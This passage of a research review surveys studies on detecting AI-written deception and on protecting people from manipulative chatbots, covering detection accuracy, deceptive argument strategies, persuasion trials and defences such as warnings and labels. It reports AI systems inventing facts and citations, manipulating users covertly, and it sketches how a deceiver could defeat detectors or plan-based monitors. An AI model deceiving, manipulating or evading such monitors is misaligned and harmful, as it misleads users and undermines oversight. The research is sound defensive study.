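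Shared mistakes are predictable, so a deceiver can exploit them. Jakesch and colleagues trained software to predict which profiles people would take for human, then used it to select AI-written profiles that fitted people's rules of thumb. Readers judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that humans had written. The selected profiles contained more of the features that people wrongly took as signs of a human writer, although the models hadn't become any better at writing.

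*Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) found that readers caught AI-written fake product reviews more easily when the rating was high, apparently because flawless praise seemed too good to be true. A faker who knows this may be able to avoid suspicion by giving four stars and adding a minor complaint about the packaging.

Most people have not become better at recognising AI writing since then. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), readers rated AI-written and human-written news almost equally likely to be machine-written (d = 0.04). After about 30 items, their accuracy declined and they increasingly called everything fake, so telling people to stay alert may mainly make them suspicious. Specialists don't necessarily do better. In studies collected in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), surgeons couldn't pick out AI-written personal statements and clinicians couldn't pick out AI-written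 psychological advice.

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found that people who were told after each text whether they were right became better at detecting AI-generated text and at knowing when they were guessing. Jakesch and colleagues found no benefit from feedback, possibly because their short profiles gave readers less to learn from.

### Experienced readers and a list of their own clues

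The people who have done best at detecting AI-written text are those who often use language models. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, first gave nine readers 60 magazine and newspaper articles. Humans had written half of them, and GPT-4o had written the rest from the same headlines. The four readers who seldom or never used language models for writing caught 57% of the AI articles and mistook about half of the human ones for AI. The five who often did caught 93% and mistook few human articles for AI. These five then judged 240 more articles, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300.

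To imitate a strategic deceiver, Russell and colleagues then paid the five experts to write down the clues they looked for and turned these into a guide. They had the model o1-pro write 30 articles designed to get past a reader who followed the guide. By majority vote, the experts still identified all 30 and mislabeled none of the 30 human articles mixed in.

The model had partly followed the guide. Experts mentioned vocabulary in 42% of their correct explanations for this batch, down from 57% for ordinary o1-pro articles. But other habits remained. For example, the guide got the model to use more varied names, but the articles then gave people titles such as "Dr" far more often than a journalist would. The experts also relied on different clues. One checked whether quotations sounded natural, while another looked at how an article flowed and why somebody would have written it. An article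 had to convince at least three of them to win the vote.

The experts were less reliable individually. One had come to treat slang and contractions as signs of a human author. That expert caught 28 of the 30 paraphrased GPT-4o articles, but only 5 of the 30 ordinary o1-pro articles, which were more informal, and none of the 30 written with the guide. Another expert caught most of the articles written with the guide but mistook 7 of the 30 human articles for AI writing.

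Russell and colleagues also gave the guide to GPT-4o and used it as the detector, which is the closest this research comes to testing a published list of signs.

| Detector | Ordinary o1-pro articles caught | Articles written to evade the guide caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without the guide | 57% | 7% |
| GPT-4o with the guide | 80% | 3% |
| Majority vote of the five experts | 97% | 100% |

The guide helped a lot until the writer had seen it, and then it didn't help at all. The experts who supplied its clues stayed accurate, presumably because they noticed more than they had written down. With 30 articles in each batch, these percentages are rough, but the gap between 3% and 100% is far too large to be chance. The experts' accuracy doesn't mean that a course could produce such readers. The researchers found one exceptional person and then recruited others with a similar background, and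 all five had learned from long use of the programs, not from a list.

Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI writing, was already about as accurate as the experts' majority vote on the same 300 articles. General-purpose language models did much worse at the time but have since caught up. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on more than 36,000 reviews, essays, stories and other documents. Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the texts that AI had written entirely, and misclassified one of 9,687 human documents as AI-written. Texts in which a model had written up or polished a person's ideas were harder to identify. In a smaller sample of these, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, recognised AI prose in 81%.

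That last group includes both the honest applicant who had a chatbot correct a cover letter and the liar who had one improve an alibi. Desai and colleagues also asked the models whether a person or an AI had come up with the ideas, and Fable 5.2 answered correctly 97% of the time. The answer would be the same for the applicant and the liar, since each thought up the content and had help with the wording.

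## Do overconfidence, vague sources and emotional language mark deceptive AI arguments?

Kleinberg and colleagues had a model rewrite false personal stories, and they tested detail as a sign of deception. For arguments, popular advice warns of overconfidence, vague sources and emotional language. These signs are of little use if honest AI text shows them just as often, or if a deceiver can tell the model to avoid them.

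A misleading AI argument does not have to sound overconfident, vague or emotional. This is true whether someone told a model to deceive or asked for a well-written answer and received one that contains false statements, though only the first is deception.

### False claims written up by GPT-3

*Synthetic Lies* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared misinformation that people wrote early in the COVID-19 pandemic with GPT-3 versions of it. The researchers chose 250 typical items and reduced each to its central claim, its purpose and the kind of evidence it gave. GPT-3 then wrote each claim as a news story and as an informal post. The researchers scored 120 pairs against advice for the public from two veteran journalists, Kovach and Rosenstiel, who tell readers to ask who the sources are, what evidence they offer and what other explanations are possible.

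| Feature | People's versions | GPT-3's versions |
|---|---|---|
| Cites a source | 35.8% | 43.3% |
| Says why the source is credible | 14.2% | 28.3% |
| Gives statistics | 5.0% | 14.2% |
| Cites an expert, study or other authority | 12.5% | 25.8% |
| Admits uncertainty or other possibilities | 0.8% | 19.2% |
| Sounds certain or insistent | 10.8% | 31.7% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in the first row. A reader who followed the journalists' advice would have found GPT-3's versions better supported and more open about the limits of their information. But GPT-3's versions were also insistent more often, which is a warning sign and the opposite of that openness. Emotional words were 39% more common in them too.

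Length probably explains part of the difference. In one published example, GPT-3 turned a two-sentence post into a three-paragraph news story, and a longer text has more room for every feature. Some of the admissions of doubt also came from texts in which GPT-3 had failed to support the false claim. One such text said that the sellers of a supposed cure might believe in it, but advised readers not to use it. More importantly, the study included no honest articles, so it can't show whether any of these features marks a falsehood.

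Zhou and colleagues also tested an existing misinformation detector, which caught 498 of 500 human-written items and 473 of 500 written by GPT-3. The 27 it missed tended to be calmer and more official in tone, and 21 of them mentioned an authority such as a government or the World Health Organization, although nobody had asked GPT-3 to write that way.

### Overconfidence

An AI that sounds sure can make people rely on it more. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which people adjusted how much they relied on an AI based on how confident it seemed.

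In ordinary use, the wording seems to matter much less. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim from a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Grok. Users were slightly more likely to ask for evidence after an answer that contained a hedge, such as "might" or a stated limit. If 100 users asked for evidence after unhedged answers for every 800 who carried on, about 110 would ask for every 800 who carried on after hedged ones. Confident wording had no clear relation to asking for evidence, though users disputed confident answers slightly more often. These are correlations, and users who looked something up elsewhere without saying so count as having carried on.

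The studies reviewed in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) suggest that a model's hedging is often a poor guide to whether its answer is likely to be wrong. Models hedged little, apparently because they favoured helpful, decisive-sounding answers, and they used hedging words inconsistently. In a 2023 study, models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of the quality of the explanation they had just given. Another study found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the user sounded anxious, so an answer's wording can depend on the user's tone as well as on the evidence.

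Newer models may do better, but these results show that an AI can be overconfident without anyone trying to deceive. A reader who distrusts every overconfident answer will therefore reject many honest ones. A deceiver can also make an AI hedge by adding one sentence to its instructions. Hedging may make readers rely on the text less, but the hedges don't have to apply to the claim that matters. The writer of the misleading pension article, for example, conceded that returns might disappoint in some years but didn't mention insolvency.

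### Vague sources

Chatbots often appeal to unnamed authorities in ordinary answers. Biswas and Lin detected references to research, reports or experts in 31.9% of answers, or about 21% after allowing for false detections. Only 1.3% contained a web address, although the saved conversations may have lost some links that users saw. Suppose that 21% of honest answers cite vague sources and, generously, that all deceptive ones do. If 50 of 1,000 answers are deceptive, a reader who distrusts vague sourcing will flag those 50 and about 200 honest answers.

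AI models may give precise references only when asked, and those references may not exist. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for scholarly references in four fields and looked up each reference in three databases. Depending on the model, between 11.4% and 56.8% of the references appeared to be invented. When Naser asked about the same topics without requesting references, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal one.

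The rates are probably a little high, since a web search found that 8 of 75 supposedly invented references were real. Many of the ten models were also small, cheap versions. A model that searches the web can cite real pages, but a deceiver could still choose outdated or irrelevant ones.

Invented references look convincing because, as *GhostCite* (2026) points out, academic references follow fixed templates that a model can easily imitate. The imitation isn't perfect, since a simple classifier that Naser trained to tell real references from invented ones by their text alone reached an AUC of 0.876 (0.834 on references from models left out of its training data). But no model in that test was trying to avoid detection, and the result doesn't show that readers can spot invented references unaided.

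Specialists let many invented references through. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. They counted references that matched no known work, subtracted the rate at which this happened before language models became common, and estimated that papers in four large collections contained 146,932 invented references in 2025. About 79% of the invented references in papers submitted to the preprint site arXiv got past its moderators. In biology preprints that the researchers traced to a journal, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published version.

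Moderators and reviewers don't routinely check every reference, so this is weak evidence about how well they could do if they tried. But it shows that a precise reference is little evidence of a writer's honesty. Most of the invented references appeared in small numbers in papers whose other references were real, which suggests that authors accepted a model's suggestions without checking them. Most of these authors were probably careless rather than deceptive.

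References also increase readers' trust, though by less than people sometimes claim. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten of their own questions and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. The citations linked either to relevant web pages or to random pages from other people's questions. Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points on average, and random ones by about 0.13. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

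Ding and colleagues say in their abstract that the increase held even when the citations were random, which is a generous reading of 0.13 points. They also analysed the ratings as if they were independent, although each person gave ten, and this makes small differences look more certain than they are. They compared random citations directly with none using only the answers whose citations people had checked, and found no significant difference (7.55 against 7.73). The evidence that irrelevant citations raise trust is therefore weak. But a competent deceiver would choose citations that look relevant, and those should raise trust more.

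Participants seldom checked the citations, although they only had to move the mouse over a number to see the web address. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one, but citations were checked in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them. Nobody had warned participants that some citations were irrelevant, and readers who had been warned might check more often.

### Emotional language

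Honest writing is often emotional, as in an appeal for earthquake victims or a parent's letter about a dangerous road. Emotional language would be a warning sign only if deceptive AI arguments used even more of it, perhaps because it persuades people. In experiments with political arguments, however, a plainer approach was more persuasive.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that averaged nine minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each model's instructions from a set of eight. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible.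 Moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws on an exchange of personal experiences, both did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

Across the eight sets of instructions, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. This doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, since the instructions also changed other things. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also links checkable claims to persuasion. The AI persuaded people more than expert humans did, and the number of checkable claims accounted for much of its advantage. When the researchers restricted the AI's output, it was no more persuasive than the humans. Humans who made more claims were also more persuasive.

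Telling a model to drop emotional language and supply facts may therefore not weaken a deceiver's argument, and may even strengthen it. The usual trade-off between hiding a warning sign and deceiving effectively seems not to apply here.

Emotional appeals may matter more in a long exchange with a vulnerable person. *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?* (Yeo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites simulated conversations in which some models increasingly used emotional appeals once the other party's vulnerabilities became apparent. The other party was also a model, so the simulations show what a model may try but not whether these appeals work on people.

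### Eight deceptive strategies

Yeo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the strategies used in deceptive AI arguments. They started with 840 arguments that Claude models, free to deceive, had written for an earlier study. They then had GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models write 840 more per family under the same procedure. Human coders and language models looked for deceptive patterns in the 3,360 arguments, and no model coded arguments from its own family. Five AI safety experts reduced 79 candidate patterns to eight strategies. The researchers did not measure tone, so the last column below is based on the definitions and examples of the strategies.

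| Strategy | How it works | Popular warning sign it tends to show |
|---|---|---|
| Information manipulation | Invents facts or selects data misleadingly | None |
| Uncertainty exploitation | Keeps the claim hard to test and leaves opponents to disprove it | None |
| Authority misuse | Invents endorsements or quotes experts out of context | None |
| Logical fallacies | Draws a conclusion that the premises don't support | None |
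| Topic manipulation | Attacks a distorted version of the other side, or its motives | None |
| Appeal to social norms | Argues that most people or countries already agree | Vague sources |
| Emotional manipulation | Appeals to feelings such as compassion and hope | Emotional language |
| Manipulative framing | Uses loaded words and metaphors | Emotional language |

Any of these strategies can come with overconfident wording, but none requires it. Information manipulation often appears to have specific sources. In the example given, the source is a supposed World Health Organization report with an exact percentage of imported medicines that are counterfeit or substandard. The example of uncertainty exploitation has some urgency, since it includes a question about whether the world has time to wait for perfect electric cars. But the strategy is to demand that the other side prove a negative,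 which a writer can do calmly.

In the experiment, 602 people each considered ten topics, such as lab-grown meat, drone registration and a ban on petrol cars. The researchers had chosen topics on which many people were undecided. Participants rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of 250 to 300 words by Claude Sonnet 4, and rated the claim again. Half of the arguments supported the participant's initial view and half opposed it. In each of eight groups, every argument used the same strategy. A ninth group read arguments that combined three strategies, and a control group read only factual arguments.

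Counting any movement towards the argument as a success, the reported rates were as follows.

| Strategy | Argument supports the reader's view | Argument opposes the reader's view |
|---|---|---|
| Information manipulation | 35.2% | 69.7% |
| Uncertainty exploitation | 28.2% | 57.3% |
| Authority misuse | 27.0% | 39.7% |
| Topic manipulation | 27.3% | 39.0% |

The scale partly explains the gap between the columns, because somebody who already agrees at 6 out of 7 can move up by only one point but down by five. The comparison with factual arguments is more useful because the control group used the same scale. Information manipulation and uncertainty exploitation both changed opponents' views significantly more than factual arguments did.

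The arguments that combined information manipulation, emotional manipulation and loaded framing persuaded people no more than the strongest single strategy did, so there was no sign that a deceiver with false facts needs to add emotion. People who said they knew a topic well were harder to persuade, particularly when the argument exploited uncertainty. People who did better on a short test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were also harder to persuade.

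Only 20 texts represented each strategy, one for each side of each topic, and all came from the same model, so some of the differences could reflect how well those particular texts turned out. The experiment also measured people's opinions immediately after they read the texts, on topics where they may not have held firm views.

### Doubting the figures but believing the story

When participants in the main experiment changed their minds, the most common reasons were that the argument felt like logical reasoning (52.8%) and that it offered a new perspective (49.1%). About a third said it felt authoritative. Yeo and colleagues also asked ten people to think aloud while reading arguments that used the two most effective strategies.

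Several people noticed that something was wrong and were persuaded anyway. One called a statistic absurdly high but said the situation seemed possible without the numbers. Another, who strongly opposed a ban on petrol cars, doubted the invented pollution figures but still moved to neutral. A third questioned the figures in an argument about investment but thought its explanation for slow domestic development seemed true.

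Arguments that exploited uncertainty often moved the discussion to risks that participants had not considered. One participant had been thinking about hidden cameras on drones and came to support regulation after reading about collisions with aircraft. Another said that such arguments are more persuasive because no one knows the future.

Ten interviews can't show how common these reactions are, but they reveal a problem with teaching warning signs. A reader may correctly recognise a suspicious figure and still accept the conclusion it was meant to support. If the figure was the only evidence, a reader who rejects it should return to their original opinion, but by then the story may seem plausible without it.

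One participant did resist an argument after noticing that it gave only one side, moving slightly against it and wanting to see both sides. Yeo and colleagues warn that a model could respond with a biased version of both, leaving readers thinking they had weighed the matter fairly.

### Told to deceive, or only to persuade

The models in the political experiments were told to persuade, and most were not told to lie, but their claims were less accurate when they made more of them. Hackenburg and colleagues rated accuracy with a model that could search the web, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. That is at least nine inaccurate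 claims per conversation instead of about two.

In these conversations, the versions with the most factual detail were the least accurate. That is the opposite of what readers would expect if they had learned from research on personal accounts to treat rich detail as a sign of truth.

Hackenburg and colleagues came close to comparing a deceptive model with one that was only trying to persuade. They gave Llama 3.1 405B the same information-heavy instructions with and without an order to use fabricated information. The order raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points and did not make the model more persuasive. Either the model largely failed to follow the order, or it was already fabricating so much that the order added little. In both cases, a reader would have had little chance of telling the two versions apart by their error rates, and even less by their tone.

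This result seems to conflict with the one from Yeo and colleagues, in which false or selective information beat factual arguments, but the comparisons were different. The Llama model could already make many claims over a whole conversation, and a few more false ones added little. The factual arguments in Yeo and colleagues' study were limited to one short message and to true claims. Lying may help a persuader most when there are few striking facts to use.

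## Do lessons and live warnings protect people from manipulative AI?

Some of the people Yeo and colleagues interviewed noticed an absurd statistic but changed their minds anyway. So a lesson that helps people recognise manipulation may not protect them from it. To be useful, the lesson also has to affect what they believe or do afterwards, without making them reject honest arguments.

### Learning the techniques in advance

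Many of these lessons are based on inoculation, which the psychologist William McGuire proposed in 1961 by analogy with vaccination. As *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) describes it, people first realise that a view they hold is open to attack, and then practise answering weakened versions of the attack. *When Truth Misleads* (2026) distinguishes issue-specific inoculation, which prepares people for particular false claims, from technique-based inoculation, which prepares them for methods that could support any claim. The technique-based kind is more ambitious because it is meant to work even when the teacher doesn't know what the next false claim will be.

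The psychologists Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden took this approach in *Bad News*, an online game that teaches players the techniques of misinformation by having them produce it. In a later experiment, they and other researchers bought YouTube ads to show 90-second lessons to about 5.4 million users. The videos gave weakened examples of emotional language, scapegoating and false dichotomies (pretending that there are only two options). According to Komissarov, each view cost about five US cents, and viewers were better at identifying manipulative content in later tests.

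After playing *Bad News*, people rated tweets that used the techniques as less reliable than they had before. The YouTube test measured whether people could recognise manipulation. Neither test directly measured whether people could tell truth from falsehood, so someone could improve on both and still believe a false claim made calmly or reject a true one made emotionally.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

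The reanalysis that Gawronski and colleagues cite, by Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham, found that inoculation games made players more suspicious without improving their discrimination. A later meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, cited in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), found that inoculation improved discrimination without making people distrustful in general. Both findings could be right, because the reanalysis covered only games and other kinds of inoculation may work better. The meta-analysis had far more participants, so it should count for more in estimating the average effect.

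But Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite five studies, with 7,286 people in total, that tested a lesson about emotional manipulation. People became better at identifying the technique but no better at telling true content from false. They improved at the latter only when the researchers combined the lesson with a prompt to think about accuracy.

The choice of test items can hide this problem. Suppose a reader accepts 60% of messages, whether they are true or false. After a lesson, the reader rejects every message that contains emotional language and treats the rest as before. The table shows how this reader would do on three invented tests.

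| Test | False messages with emotional language | True messages with emotional language | False messages accepted | True messages accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items match the lesson | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Emotional language is equally common in both | 50% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Deceivers have dropped emotional language | 0% | 20% | 60% | 48% |

The lesson looks very successful on the first test. On the second, it has only made the reader more suspicious, and on the third, it has led the reader to trust lies more than truths, as in the earlier example of deceivers who hid their overconfidence. If every false item in a test contains a technique from the lesson and no true item does, the test can't show how the lesson affects readers' judgment of falsehoods that lack the technique. Pooling many such tests wouldn't help, because they all have the same gap. A better test would include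 true and false items, each with and without the technique, and report the results for all four combinations separately.

### Recognising manipulation and resisting it

A conversation with an AI is harder to prepare for than a set of news items, because manipulative replies can be mixed in with useful ones. Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared lessons before a conversation with warnings during it. Their 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a work presentation. At scripted points, the chatbot flattered them, favoured particular brands, claimed human feelings or otherwise tried to steer them.

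Two groups learned about these tactics beforehand, and two others received live alerts from a separate program that read each reply. One group in each pair also had to respond to the prompts before continuing. A fifth group, which had no protection, followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Live alerts that required no response reduced this to 53.7%. When the alerts required a response, the rate was 63.0%, which was not clearly different from either of the other two rates. The advance lessons had no significant effect, but with about 30 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one.

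Participants could flag any reply that seemed manipulative, but 80% never flagged one of the scripted attempts. The alerts that changed people's behavior had no clear effect on how much manipulation they reported noticing. People flagged the chatbot's claims to have human feelings more often than its flattery (14.0% versus 4.0%), but followed its recommendations about as often in both cases (73.3% and 77.0%). Testing only whether people can spot techniques may therefore be a poor way to measure whether they will resist them.

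### Learning about motives and training

A warning can also explain why an AI might mislead people, without listing signs to look for. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a few sentences of this kind on 3,208 Americans. The sentences explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be instructed to persuade, and may present information selectively. Participants then talked to a model that tried to change their political views. In the first study, GPT-4.1 argued about housing, using either facts or emotional appeals, and in the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 issues.

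Without a warning, people moved an average of 8.4 points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale. The warning reduced this movement by 48% (margin of error 37% to 59%). In the second study, also telling some participants which side the model would take made no detectable difference.

The warning may have removed more than half of the actual persuasion. The models usually argued against a person's starting view, and people who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one the second time even if nobody argues with them. Some of the 8.4 points probably came from this tendency, which a warning would not affect.

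Every model in these studies was trying to persuade, so Orchinik and Rand can't say whether warned people would also learn less from a balanced model. Warned participants' general trust in AI fell only 0.8 points more on a 100-point scale than unwarned participants' trust did, a difference that could be due to chance. This is encouraging, but people could keep trusting AI in general while discounting everything a particular chatbot tells them.

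In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a longer lesson about how AI works. Their tutorial, LLMimic, takes about 15 minutes and has people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers, and then choose whichever of two acceptable responses earns a higher reward. The lesson includes a few examples of manipulation and emotional appeals, but most of it is about how a model comes to produce such text.

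The 274 participants took the LLMimic tutorial or watched a video on the history of AI, then interacted with one of three AI agents. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one asked for money for no particular cause, and one recommended hotels and featured some of them. The tutorial reduced the odds that people complied with the agent by 42%. If half of an untrained group would have complied, about 37% of a trained group would. The true effect could be much smaller or larger, since the margin of error runs from a 4% to a 65% reduction in the odds. Participants also did not spend real money.

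Trained participants complied less in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial may build general resistance. There is weak evidence that its effect was more selective. Among those who agreed to pay, trained participants offered more than untrained ones to the charity ($72 versus $63) and less for the unexplained request ($43 versus $61), but too few people paid to support a firm conclusion. Trained participants also rated the hotel agent as more truthful.

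The tutorial raised people's scores on a questionnaire about their understanding of AI, but those scores did not explain who resisted. The tutorial may have worked by making people think about the agent's aims, or just by making them more wary.

### Live warnings from the manipulator's own plan

The largest reduction in influence came from a system that told people, in real time, how an AI adviser was manipulating them. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask an AI for advice on a subject they were unsure about, such as whether companies can be trusted with their data. The adviser, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful conclusion. Before each reply, it planned which, if any, of 17 tactics and five hidden incentives to use.

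Of the participants, 250 saw an ordinary chat and 238 used DISARM, an interface that displayed warnings based on the chatbot's plan. After the third reply, DISARM users saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, along with the type of pressure it had just applied. From then on, a small tag appeared under every manipulative reply. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase and showed the name of the tactic and what the chatbot might gain from it.

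Participants rated their belief in a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Those without warnings moved 15.3 points towards the adviser's goal, compared with 3.3 points for those with warnings (d = 0.50). Persuasion may not explain all of the warned group's shift, because the system offered people topics they had rated low, and low ratings tend to rise when people are asked again.

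Warned participants rarely confronted the adviser. They questioned its motives in fewer than 5% of their messages and asked for sources in about 1%, while 40% of messages showed no resistance. Participants who more often argued with what it said tended to be swayed less, but they may have been harder to persuade in the first place.

DISARM may have succeeded partly because Smith and colleagues had instructed the adviser to back off when somebody pushed back. If warnings led people to push back more, those people then faced a gentler adviser, whereas a determined manipulator might have switched to a subtler approach.

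### Warnings that have only the text

DISARM could name each tactic because the adviser had written it down. A real manipulator has no reason to share its plan, so a practical system would have to identify tactics from the conversation alone. Smith and colleagues tried this and gave up. Two of them separately labelled 100 of the adviser's replies, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's agreement with the two researchers was between 0.01 and 0.11.

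Suppose two people each label half of the replies manipulative. They would agree on 50% of the replies by chance alone. A kappa of 0.4 would mean they agreed on 70%, and a kappa of 0.05 would mean they agreed on about 53%.

The 12-point benefit therefore applies to warnings based on information that a user's software would not have. Better software may narrow the gap, since Smith and colleagues piloted one classifier and did not develop it further. But the two human annotators disagreed with each other, which suggests a limit that better software might not overcome. A manipulative adviser and a kind one can give the same compliment and differ only in what they plan to do. If annotators can't agree on which compliments are manipulative, their labels won't be reliable enough to train a classifier.

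The live alerts in the trip-planning experiment came from a program that read only the text, and they reduced compliance by 18 percentage points. The manipulation there followed a script built around five known patterns, which probably made it easier to detect. DISARM's adviser was subtler because the researchers toned down its manipulation after a pilot study, in which it was so obvious that people saw little use for the warnings. Text-based warnings may therefore work best against manipulation crude enough to match a known pattern.

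The notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, which all of DISARM's users saw, may have been what protected them, rather than the accurate tags. Orchinik and Rand got a substantial effect from a general warning without tags. No group in the DISARM experiment saw the notice alone. If the notice provided most of the protection, a simple warning would protect people nearly as well, but it would probably make them resist an honest adviser too.

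### Labels on sponsored advice

A completely accurate warning can still give shoppers little protection. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a large catalogue. The researchers randomly made one in five of the displayed books "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Some participants used a search page, and the rest talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

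| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

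The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Active promotion had raised the rate 34.4 points above that of the neutral chatbot, so the warning and labels removed about a sixth of the increase. Even at the favourable end of the margin of error, they would have removed only a little over a third. The comparison is also slightly less reliable because the researchers tested the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one.

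The low accuracy in the labelled group overstates how much people missed. Participants were asked which books the assistant had seemed biased towards, and someone who had seen an open advertisement might not call it bias.

One reason the labels had so little effect may be that a sponsored book could be as good as any other, so people had no strong reason to avoid it. Political views are different, because people start with a position they may want to defend. Another reason is that the labels didn't reveal how the chatbot was steering people. It praised sponsored books heavily, but the tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. A reader who has learned to treat caveats as a sign of honesty would misread them here.

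The chatbot in the last row of the table had instructions to avoid suspicion. It gave the other books fuller descriptions and personalised its praise less. People noticed the promotion less often, but they chose a third fewer sponsored books than when the chatbot promoted them openly. Hiding the promotion made the chatbot less persuasive, whereas persuaders in the political experiments seemed to lose no influence when they replaced emotional appeals with facts. Even so, people chose sponsored books much more often with the covert chatbot than with the neutral one.

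### Help from an honest AI

An alternative to teaching people to resist AI is to give them an AI that helps them judge what they read. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for a month. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news headlines and their pictures were real or fake, discussed them with GPT-4o, and judged them again. They then judged new items alone.

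With the AI's help, accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points, but people did not get better at spotting fakes on their own. In the last session, accuracy on the new items at the end was 15.3 points lower than in the first session, almost entirely because people missed more fakes. Accuracy at the start of a session, before any help, also fell by 6.8 points, but that drop could be due to chance.

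Rani and colleagues suggest that people came to depend on the AI or were tired after using it. They don't describe a comparison group that didn't use the AI, so harder items or waning interest could also explain the decline. The result is better evidence that people didn't learn from the conversations than that the conversations harmed them.

People had good reason to defer to this AI because the researchers had already removed the items it got wrong, but the same habit would be dangerous with a manipulative adviser. Some conversations may teach more than others. In exploratory correlations, participants whose AI asked guiding questions tended to be more accurate before receiving help, while those whose AI gave away the answer at the start tended to be less accurate.

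### What the persuaders knew

A defence may work in a trial because the persuader isn't trying to get around it. The table lists what each persuader knew.

| Trial | Defence | What the persuader knew about it |
|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | General warning | No instructions about it reported |
| Fan and colleagues | Tutorial on how models learn | Same instructions whether or not people had taken the tutorial |
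| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Lessons or live alerts | Nothing reported; the manipulation followed a script |
| Smith and colleagues | Live warnings from the adviser's plan | Same adviser with and without warnings; no instructions about them reported |
| Salvi and colleagues, labelled version | Warning and labels | Knew that labels would appear, and had to disclose sponsorship |
| Salvi and colleagues, covert version | None | Had instructions to avoid detection |
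| Rani and colleagues | Conversations with a helpful AI | No persuader to resist; the fake news items were fixed in advance |

Only the chatbot in the labelled version had information about a defence that people were using. It sometimes turned the label into a selling point by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality. But nobody had trained it to overcome the label, and it received no feedback on what worked. The covert chatbot came closer to being a strategic deceiver, although its users had no warning for it to overcome.

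None of these trials optimised a persuader against the defence. A single search of the preprint site arXiv in December 2026 found no other trial that did, but it could easily have missed one. The nearest evidence comes from the rewriting experiments, in which a model with information about the test could usually pass it.

The defences would probably fail in different ways. Alerts triggered by known patterns are the most vulnerable, because a persuader can test its replies against a copy of the detector before sending them. Warnings based on the persuader's written plan would fail if it learned to write a harmless plan and follow another. A general warning about motives gives the persuader no particular feature to remove, but the persuader could still try to win back trust, for instance by admitting that AI can be biased.

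### Distrust of honest messages and false reassurance

Most of these trials could not measure whether a defence also harms honest communication, because they contained no honest persuader. DISARM's users rated the adviser's intentions at 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 among people without warnings. Their distrust was sensible because the adviser was manipulating them, but the same tags might have made them distrust an honest adviser as much. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a test in which a live fact-checking monitor improved people's judgement overall but led them away from accurate content when the monitor was wrong.

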